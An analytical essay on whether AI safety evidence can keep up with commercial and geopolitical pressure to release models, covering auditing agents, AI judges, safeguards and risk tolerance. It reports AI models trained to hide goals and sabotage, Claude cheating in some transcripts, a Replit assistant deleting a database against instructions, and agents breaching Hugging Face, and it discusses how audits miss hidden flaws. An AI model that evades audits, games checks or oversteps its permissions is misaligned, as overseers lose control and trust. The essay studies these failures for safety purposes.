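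Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the application, put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave a headline figure of $441 billion for those commitments. Either sum is many times the company's yearly revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic must pay for the computing even though its customers can leave at any time.

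This makes waiting expensive. Developers sign computing contracts expecting rapid growth, and to grow they need models that customers prefer. If a developer holds back its best model while a rival releases one, customers may switch, but it still owes the same amount for computing. Anthropic was taking in about $180 million a day in the third quarter. A delayed launch would not stop those sales, since the older models would still be available. Anthropic would lose only the business that went to rivals, though that could still be a lot. Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth that quarter partly to customers' dislike of some of its recent models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

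Investors add to the pressure because they pay for expected growth. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion in its own listing. Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought listing first could be decisive, since investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once. A company competing for that investment has good reason to want the leading model on sale when it lists.

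The pressure on Anthropic also has limits. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it could survive a delay of some months. Outside shareholders will also find it hard to force a release. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects against shareholders' profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and a company the founders control will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

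The founders' view of competition therefore matters more than a shareholder revolt. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own. If the founders believe this, they have a reason to hurry however much money the company has.

### Unused ability as a reason to hurry

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) also makes a public case for faster adoption, presenting the adoption gap as a problem for whole economies. It reports that a "power user", at the 95th percentile of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, uses seven times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" as the median subscriber. OpenAI measured this by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Per message, the gap is almost threefold. The average OpenAI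 employee uses 15 times as much as the median subscriber.

These numbers measure how unevenly people use the product, not how much of its ability goes unused. If every subscriber used it twice as much, the ratio would still be seven. The heaviest users of almost anything consume several times the median, and someone who wants help with an email does not need a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that the measure is an imperfect proxy and does not capture the most its tools can do. Some of its other figures are better evidence of unused ability. Among active users at organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

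OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that the average subscriber in the leading countries used three times as much thinking as the average subscriber in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI notes that a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who subscribe there may be unusually keen users. The threefold gap is therefore a poor measure of how far a country's whole population has adopted AI.

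OpenAI's argument for closing the gap quickly is that slow adopters risk falling behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse", as George Osborne put it in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the company's programme for governments. On this view, a government that waits for more evidence gives up growth, perhaps permanently. OpenAI, which offers governments programmes for schools, health services and start-ups, gains customers if they accept the argument. If the tools turn out to be unsafe, pupils, patients and taxpayers will bear much of the harm.

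There are benefits to set against that risk. In a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time, though people with the most time to save may also be more likely to seek out those features. But the adoption argument is a reason to widen the use of models already on sale, and a poor reason to release the next one sooner. A new model immediately widens the gap between what models can do and how people use them, because people take time to learn its abilities. A government could accept everything OpenAI says about training and access and still insist on stronger evidence before each release.

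### Rivalry between states

Governments may also have their own reasons to want speed. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reports on a Harvard student debate on U.S. policy, which aims to preserve American dominance in AI and keep rules "minimally burdensome". Supporters of the policy argued that falling behind technologically was the greatest danger. They said the first country to gain a decisive advantage could deter the others, so the United States should not slow down to wait for legislators to write proper rules. Opponents replied that speed does not produce security by itself, and that the same models could make it easier for others to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons.

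A government that accepts the first argument has a reason to remove rules that would require developers to show more evidence. The developers gain, and the state may too if it wins the race, but an accident could harm people in every country, including those that aren't competing.

The case for haste is weaker if the leading country is far ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead allows the leader to be safer, so a government that claims a comfortable lead has to explain why it cannot use some of it to be more cautious. It might answer that no realistic lead is enough because its enmity with the rival is so great or the advantage from winning so decisive.

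*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race between states is not always the most dangerous kind. It models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are moderately hostile, the one behind waits until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the one behind gambles on an unsafe version because it has little chance of winning otherwise, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. By this reasoning, keeping a capable and hostile rival slightly behind could make it more reckless.

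Some experimental evidence supports the idea that losing encourages risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development, falling behind led to unsafe choices. People in a short game have much less to lose than a government, so the result is only suggestive.

### Testers who need the developer's permission

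Outside testers could correct a developer that has persuaded itself to release a model early, but they need the developer's permission to examine the model before launch. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some testers reported that they now had days to do work they used to have weeks for. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other groups and soon reach its usage limit.

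Such limits weaken the evidence. By the rule of three, a tester who can send only 3,000 queries and sees no failure can claim at best that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. More skill will not improve that bound if the tester relies on counting failures. Money also limits testing. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered building a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

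The developer gains from a short test because it can launch sooner. A tester who objects too strongly may lose access to the next model, and the public may never learn which tests were skipped for lack of time. A legal right of access would remove this pressure on testers, particularly if their funding also came from someone other than the developers. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training, since a model can already cause harm then, but this would require even more cooperation from the developer.

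The evidence for this dependence comes from a few interviews. It shows that testers have a motive to be tactful, but not how often they have softened a finding. Developers also benefit from tough outside tests, because customers and regulators have little reason to trust praise from a tester who never criticises.

### What holds developers back

Liability makes developers pay for harm to others, but a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose that releasing a month early would earn a company $500 million and add a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the company should wait. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million, and it would profit from going ahead. A company worth $965 billion, which is Anthropic's valuation, has an expected loss of up to $965 million and would do better to wait.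 The other figures are invented, but the example shows that high valuations give owners more to lose as well as creating pressure for growth.

This works only if a court can trace the harm to the model and the company believes the one-in-1,000 estimate. Both are easier for familiar accidents than for a new kind of catastrophe.

Governments can also make a rushed release costly. During a standoff between Anthropic and the US administration in June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum on the "chilling effect" of government intervention. He suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. A developer facing that risk gains from having good safety evidence ready before launch, but it may also decide to tell the government less.

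Customers discipline developers more steadily. Jensen and colleagues point out that θ may be low, or even negative, where only safe products sell. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but often crashed, so its maker has to improve safety and performance together. Many businesses want the same of an AI agent that handles their payments or edits their code. They will notice if it makes a mistake every week, and they can switch to another supplier. They are much less likely to notice that it would help one user in ten million to build a weapon, and that failure would hurt other people more than it hurt them. Commercial demand for reliability therefore mainly reduces the common failures that testers can already measure.

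Race models often leave out forces that discourage racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team takes the whole prize, every precaution slows a team down, and no court, customer or regulator can change the payoffs. Racing follows almost directly from those assumptions. A developer that can earn good profits in second place has less reason to gamble, and one whose customers pay for safety may not have to choose between safety and speed.

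In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the size of the danger matters more to the outcome, because firms that expect a serious disaster can hold each other back. The model assumes that firms know how large the danger is. Real developers have to estimate it from tests that may be inconclusive, and a developer under pressure to release can choose a lower estimate.

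## The argument that assurance can keep up

Optimists about assurance think evaluators have more time than the pace of model launches suggests, because a hospital can decline to rely on a model that its developer released before anyone had shown it was safe. Some also expect AI to do much of the testing, and others point out that engineers can limit the damage from a system they do not fully understand. Each of these arguments can hold even if the others fail.

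### High-stakes users who wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that safety assurance can keep up because AI is adopted slowly, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They separate AI methods, such as language models, from the applications companies build on them and people's adoption of those applications. Methods can improve suddenly. Applications take longer because developers have to find out what goes wrong in real settings, and adoption is slower still because people must change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so the speed of adoption matters more for safety than the speed of research.

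High stakes slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis.

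Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety caused much of this difference in speed. A car company could not move to harder roads until its cars were safe enough on easier ones. Companies that hurried did badly. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

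If hospitals and airlines behave this way, no assurance gap opens in their use of AI, however fast the models improve, because they refuse any tool whose U is above their T.

Businesses would delay deploying unreliable AI. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through general research tasks and simulated customer service, repeating each task five times. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 70% chance of success on every task scores only 0.16, although both have the same accuracy. A business could give the first agent only the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but it would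 have to check all of the second agent's work.

Accuracy rose sharply over the two years in which companies released these models. Overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, Narayanan said in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* He concluded that, for now, an AI agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks. The newest models broke customer-service rules much less often than older ones, so some kinds of reliability are improving faster than the average.

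Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They accept that companies may race where harm is hard to trace to a product, as happened with social media. They also accept that regulators could be too late if people rapidly adopted AI for consequential tasks, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this. That September, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledged that new abilities now reach users almost instantly. They also said their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself.

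Consumer adoption has been more limited than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These numbers fit the argument, but they are old for such a fast-moving field.

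Programming is a harder case because coding agents have spread quickly. Narayanan replies that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the spread of coding assistants to human review, which catches many errors before they take effect. Review works only if reviewers read the code carefully. Hospitals and banks also run software from outside suppliers, so AI-written code can reach them even if they haven't decided to adopt AI.

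Slow adoption offers much less protection against people who do not need reliability. An attacker can try a hack ten times and profit from one success. The state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage did not need a regulator's approval or have to reorganise an institution first. Developers are also among the first to use their own models, often for work that affects the safety of the next model. The argument from slow adoption is therefore strongest for accidents in medicine, transport and finance, and weakest for misuse and internal deployment.

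### AI that audits AI

Time helps only if someone uses it to gather evidence. AI may be able to gather evidence much faster than people can, so the supply could grow along with the models' abilities.

Researchers test automated auditors by giving a model a hidden flaw and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that its agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

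In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. In ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write many varied pieces of text for the model being tested to continue.

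Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its flaw. Flaws were hardest to find in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A more capable investigator might do better, but a future model's flaws might also be harder to find than ones researchers planted.

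*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms. Every model in it had a planted flaw, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. False alarms matter because a developer that gets too many will start to ignore them. One tool, meant to make the audited model more honest, often led it to report faults it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five correctly.

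The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. It was also small. At 95% confidence, catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and no false alarms in two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

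Suppose an audit catches 58% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. An evaluator who gave a model a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw would still give it about a 5% chance after a clean audit. If the audit caught 99% of flawed models, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Current automated audits can strengthen the case for a release, but a clean result is too weak as evidence to support a strict limit on risk.

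AI can also help fix the problems an audit finds. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between each model's safety score and a perfect score. On deception it closed 85%, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%, though unlike Claude they could not test and revise their proposals. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, then worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, almost as much as the 72% achieved by Anthropic's full safety training.

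If weaker models can keep correcting stronger ones, safety work will no longer depend on the number of human researchers. But the scores measure only failures that have a benchmark. Claude also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to look for cheating, so the count excludes any attempts it missed.

Narayanan is optimistic about adoption but doubts that AI will take over evaluation. In his lecture, he argued that AI does best when a computer can verify the answer, but that deciding what to measure in law or journalism takes human judgement. He expects people to spend more time on evaluation as AI does more of the building.

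### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics is the clearest case in which checking has kept up with AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) explains that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days, working under one researcher. The following month, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of agents working under the company's staff produced in 24 days. The human-written proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the project found errors in it, mostly minor.

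A proof checker is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether the author was trying to deceive anyone. People still have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is easy to confirm because it is short: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

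Nobody has a comparable statement of "safe behaviour". Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who asks a model for a persuasive email. The same email could be ordinary marketing or an attempt to steal a password, depending on what the attacker does with it, and the model may never receive that information. A formal definition of safety would have to describe both the model's output and the people and systems it affects. Bloomfield and Rushby consider current proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative.

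Engineers can still prove narrower claims about the software around a model. They could show, for example, that a payment system never makes a payment over $1,000 without a person's approval, whatever request it receives from the AI agent. But the agent could still send $900 to a fraudster.

### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

When no proof is possible, one model often has to judge another. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten frontier models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was much weaker, or absent, for actions by other models or people. A developer can therefore reduce this bias by using a different model as the judge.

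Models used as judges may favour their own answers less than earlier studies suggested. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies that had found this preference. On average, 89.6% of the apparent preference came from the judges' uncertainty about which answer was better.

A model that judges another model impartially can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. It is more worrying for assurance that the more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great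 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept 2.1%. In the worst case both accept 5%, because the less accurate model catches none of the false claims that the other misses.

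Choosing models from different developers helped surprisingly little. In one comparison it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, that share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate judge may therefore help more than choosing one from a different developer.

Evaluators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that 61 is smaller than 72, both have made a mistake. Checking for contradictions misses errors that the models make consistently, which are the hardest to notice. If related models write, take and grade the safety tests, thousands of results may provide little independent evidence. Human review and physical experiments are slower, but their errors are less likely to match a model's.

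### Safeguards that work without full knowledge

Engineers do not always need to know everything a component can do. They have long used off-the-shelf software of uncertain quality in critical systems by surrounding it with simpler parts that they understand better. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same approach for AI, with several different guards that monitor the model while it runs and block dangerous actions, and further measures to limit the damage if the guards fail.

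In the formula U = *c* × *s*, this lowers *s* even if nobody can reduce *c*. The earlier example needed safeguards forty times more reliable, and one extra layer would be enough if it stopped 39 of every 40 harms that got past the others. As with AI judges, the calculation fails if the trick that defeats the other layers also defeats the extra one.

Many useful defences lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor favour email filters against phishing, screening of orders for materials that could be used in biological weapons, and strict limits on what each program can access. These defences also work against human attackers, so governments and companies can strengthen them before they know what the next model can do.

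A staged release can reveal problems that testing missed, and the developer can then withdraw the model or restrict its abilities. Suppose the first stage covers a million uses and monitors notice every failure. What the developer learns depends on how rare the failure is:

| Failure rate | Expected failures in the first stage | Chance of seeing at least one | Expected failures per day at a billion uses |
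|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 |

The first row is the ideal case for learning from use. If each failure is a wrong refund, the company can repay 100 customers and fix the fault before it affects 100,000 people a day. This approach requires harm to be visible, limited and reversible. With some preparation, even a serious error may meet these conditions. When an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database against instructions, a separate backup would have been the natural remedy.

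If each failure in the last row could kill thousands of people, a successful first stage would provide almost no reassurance. Staged release also works poorly when harm takes a long time to appear. Someone who gets help with a pathogen may not use it for years, and withdrawing the model will not erase what they have learned. A developer also cannot recall published weights. Approved testers may not show how later users will behave, because the most dangerous attackers are unlikely to be among them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning by doing when some failures are tolerable, but not when failures would be irreversible or existential. Even in those cases, they think similar monitoring could give early warning by detecting near misses.

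### Industries in which the evidence comes first

Learning from use also requires someone to collect the lessons. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation, which has mandatory incident reporting, and with medicine, where regulators track side effects after a drug goes on sale. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the United States has no comparable national system.

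Aviation and drug laws also require evidence before a product reaches the market. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has accepted its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. An airliner cannot carry passengers until regulators have certified its design. A company with weak evidence has to wait. Its rivals must meet the same standard, so a company that wants to launch first has to be the first to produce good evidence.

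Even these regulators do not know every risk in advance. Trials with a few thousand patients can miss rare side effects, so monitoring continues after approval. The approval process also makes patients wait for drugs that would help them.

The market alone may not reward careful AI developers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that buyers cannot tell a safe system from one whose maker merely advertises safety, so they will not pay extra for a safe one. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% thought responsible AI companies were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification based on how a system performs in use.

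A drug has a fixed formula and a short list of approved uses, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses and may have a successor within months. Regulators could instead approve particular uses, such as diagnosis or air traffic control. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for separate rules in each sector, and it would legally require the caution they expect from high-stakes users. It would do little about attackers, because they don't seek approval. A law that applies only when a product is sold also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during an internal test.

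## The argument that acceptable risk will rise as AI is adopted

The assurance gap can close even if testing and safeguards never catch up, because a decision-maker can raise the limit on acceptable risk, as in the earlier example. The model remains as dangerous as before. Society could also raise its limit as AI spreads. For example, a hospital that has rebuilt its work around an AI system has more to lose by refusing the next version than it had by refusing the first.

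People can predict that acceptable risk will rise as AI is adopted without thinking that it should. Others might think that AI's benefits justify more risk but doubt that the public will ever agree. The prediction depends on how people and organisations have behaved around other dangerous technologies. Whether they would be right to accept more risk depends on what they stand to gain and on who decides.

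### What people put up with and what they accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial nuclear power, tried to measure how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance by trial and error. If so, accident statistics reveal people's preferences about risk, much as purchases reveal their preferences about goods. He compared an activity's deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on it or earned from it.

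Accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they accepted about a thousand times as much risk from something they chose to do, such as skiing, as from something imposed on them, such as a power station. The cube rule cannot hold for very large benefits, because a tenfold benefit would raise the acceptable chance of disaster from 0.1% to 100%.

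Starr also thought that people accept more risk from an activity when they are more aware of its benefits. He scored awareness by multiplying the amount of advertising, the usefulness of the activity and the square of the share of the population taking part. If the share of people using AI rose from 20% to 60%, this score would rise ninefold even if the product did not change. Starr admitted that the formula was arbitrary.

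Starr's figures for transport count against the idea that people tolerate more risk as use spreads. As more Americans drove and flew, the death rate per hour fell, and Starr expected the growth of air travel to increase the pressure for safety. At the same death rate, more people die when more people fly, and passengers can use their votes to press for safety. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined his curves and found that they depended heavily on assumptions and on how the data were handled.

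A deeper problem is that people may live with a risk because they have no good alternative. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) therefore asked people directly which risks they found acceptable, a method known as expressed preference. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge the benefits or the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Participants also estimated how much safer each would have to become, or how much riskier it could be, for its risk to be acceptable.

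The participants thought most of the risks were too high. They also saw little relation between an activity's risk and its benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already found the right balance. But when they named the level of risk they would accept, they allowed more for activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had argued. For a given benefit, they were stricter about hazards that were new, involuntary or poorly understood.

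People could become more tolerant of AI's risks as it becomes less new, but bystanders will still not have chosen those risks. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of a later study by Slovic and others, suggests that people may object to involuntary risks partly because such risks tend to have the potential to kill many people at once. Familiarity with AI would do little to reduce that potential.

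The survey was small, and its participants could demand more safety without giving anything up for it. Even so, it shows that the prediction is ambiguous, because people may increasingly use AI while still thinking it too dangerous, just as many people drive on roads they consider too dangerous. Developers could then interpret rising use as consent and relax their own limits, even if surveys showed that the public would accept no more risk than before.

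### How a warning sign becomes normal

Organisations can also come to accept a danger that they once ruled out, without deciding to take more risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup, and its designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rings.

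Vaughan found the same sequence again and again in the five years before the accident. Engineers noticed a sign of danger and reported it formally. They and their managers reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. That decision became the standard for the next one, so a new warning had to be worse than the last to cause alarm.

| Date | Warning | Why launches continued |
|---|---|---|
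| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring | Tests suggested that a ring with more damage would still seal |
| 1984 | Erosion appeared on more flights | The damage was within the range that engineers had already accepted |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past a primary ring | The backup ring had held |
| April 1985 | A primary ring failed to seal, and gas eroded the backup | NASA restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |
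| January 1986 | The booster company's engineers advised against launching in even colder weather | NASA managers disputed the evidence, and the company's managers overruled their engineers |

Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules and did not think they were gambling with the crew's lives. In the terms used here, they lowered their estimate of U, the highest risk consistent with the evidence, because damaged rings kept surviving. They did not openly raise T, the risk they would tolerate. But even if no rings had been damaged, 24 safe flights would have been too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 12% per flight.

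A study that begins with a disaster cannot show how often this sequence ends without one. Engineers meet many anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and an organisation that stopped for every one would achieve little. However, NASA did repeat the pattern. Managers grew used to foam falling from the shuttle's fuel tank and striking the craft, and in 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*.

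An AI developer could go through the same steps. Evaluators find an ability they had not expected, reviewers judge the safeguards sufficient, and the company releases the model. If no disaster follows, the next team treats that higher level of danger as its starting point. A developer can make this less likely by writing down, before testing, which results would stop a release, because it then has to change the rule openly instead of reinterpreting the result. The shuttle engineers could measure the damage to their rings after each flight, but a developer may never learn that its model helped someone get partway to building a biological weapon.

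### How much risk growth could justify

Anyone arguing that people would be right to accept more danger has to weigh it against the benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long a society should use an AI that makes it much richer but might kill everyone.

In Jones's model, consumption grows at a rate *g* while people use the AI, and each year of use brings a probability *d* of human extinction. After *y* years of use, each person consumes exp(*gy*) times as much as at the start, where exp is the exponential function, and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−*dy*). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that any survivors keep their new standard of living permanently.

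Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each a year, and Jones puts the value of a year of life at around $250,000, so *v* is about 6. He first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of a year of life then rises from *v* to *v* + *gy*, and expected welfare is proportional to

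exp(−*dy*) × (*v* + *gy*)

One more year of AI adds *g* to welfare if humanity survives. It also brings a probability *d* of losing everything, at a cost of *d*(*v* + *gy*). Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

*g* = *d*(*v* + *gy*)

*y* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the best duration is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three. Jones reports the same figures.

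The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If the risk is 2% a year, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10 years, so society should not use the AI at all. The threshold is *g*/*v*, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to know whether it is above or below the threshold. A safer AI can lead to more total risk, because society uses it for longer. At 0.5% a year, the best duration is 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction.

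Forty years of AI, with a one-in-three chance of extinction, raise expected welfare by only 12%. Stopping after 20 years would secure more than three quarters of that gain while lowering the chance of extinction to 18%, so even a society that accepted every assumption would lose little by being more careful.

How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists represent this with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is above 1, wealth can improve life only up to a limit. With γ = 2 and the same starting value of life, unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today, so it cannot justify a large chance of losing everything.

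| γ | Best duration at 1% risk a year | Total extinction risk | Highest one-off risk worth taking for 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The last two columns come from a second model, in which humanity faces the danger once, when it adopts the AI. Their first row uses a γ of 1.01. Even infinite consumption would justify a one-off risk of only 7.1% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3. Longer lives can justify much more risk, because a lower death rate directly offsets a chance of death, whereas each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. This example makes the strong assumption that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

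Jones's model leaves out spending money on safety and waiting until the danger is lower. He uses it to show what the decision whether to stop depends on, and does not claim to settle that decision.

The model gives little support to the prediction that tolerance for risk will rise with adoption. The highest yearly risk worth taking is *g*/*v*, and *v* increases as people get richer. At γ = 2, this limit falls from 1.7% to 0.8% a year when consumption doubles. A society that follows the model takes risks for benefits it doesn't yet have, and should become more cautious as it receives them.

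### The cost of waiting

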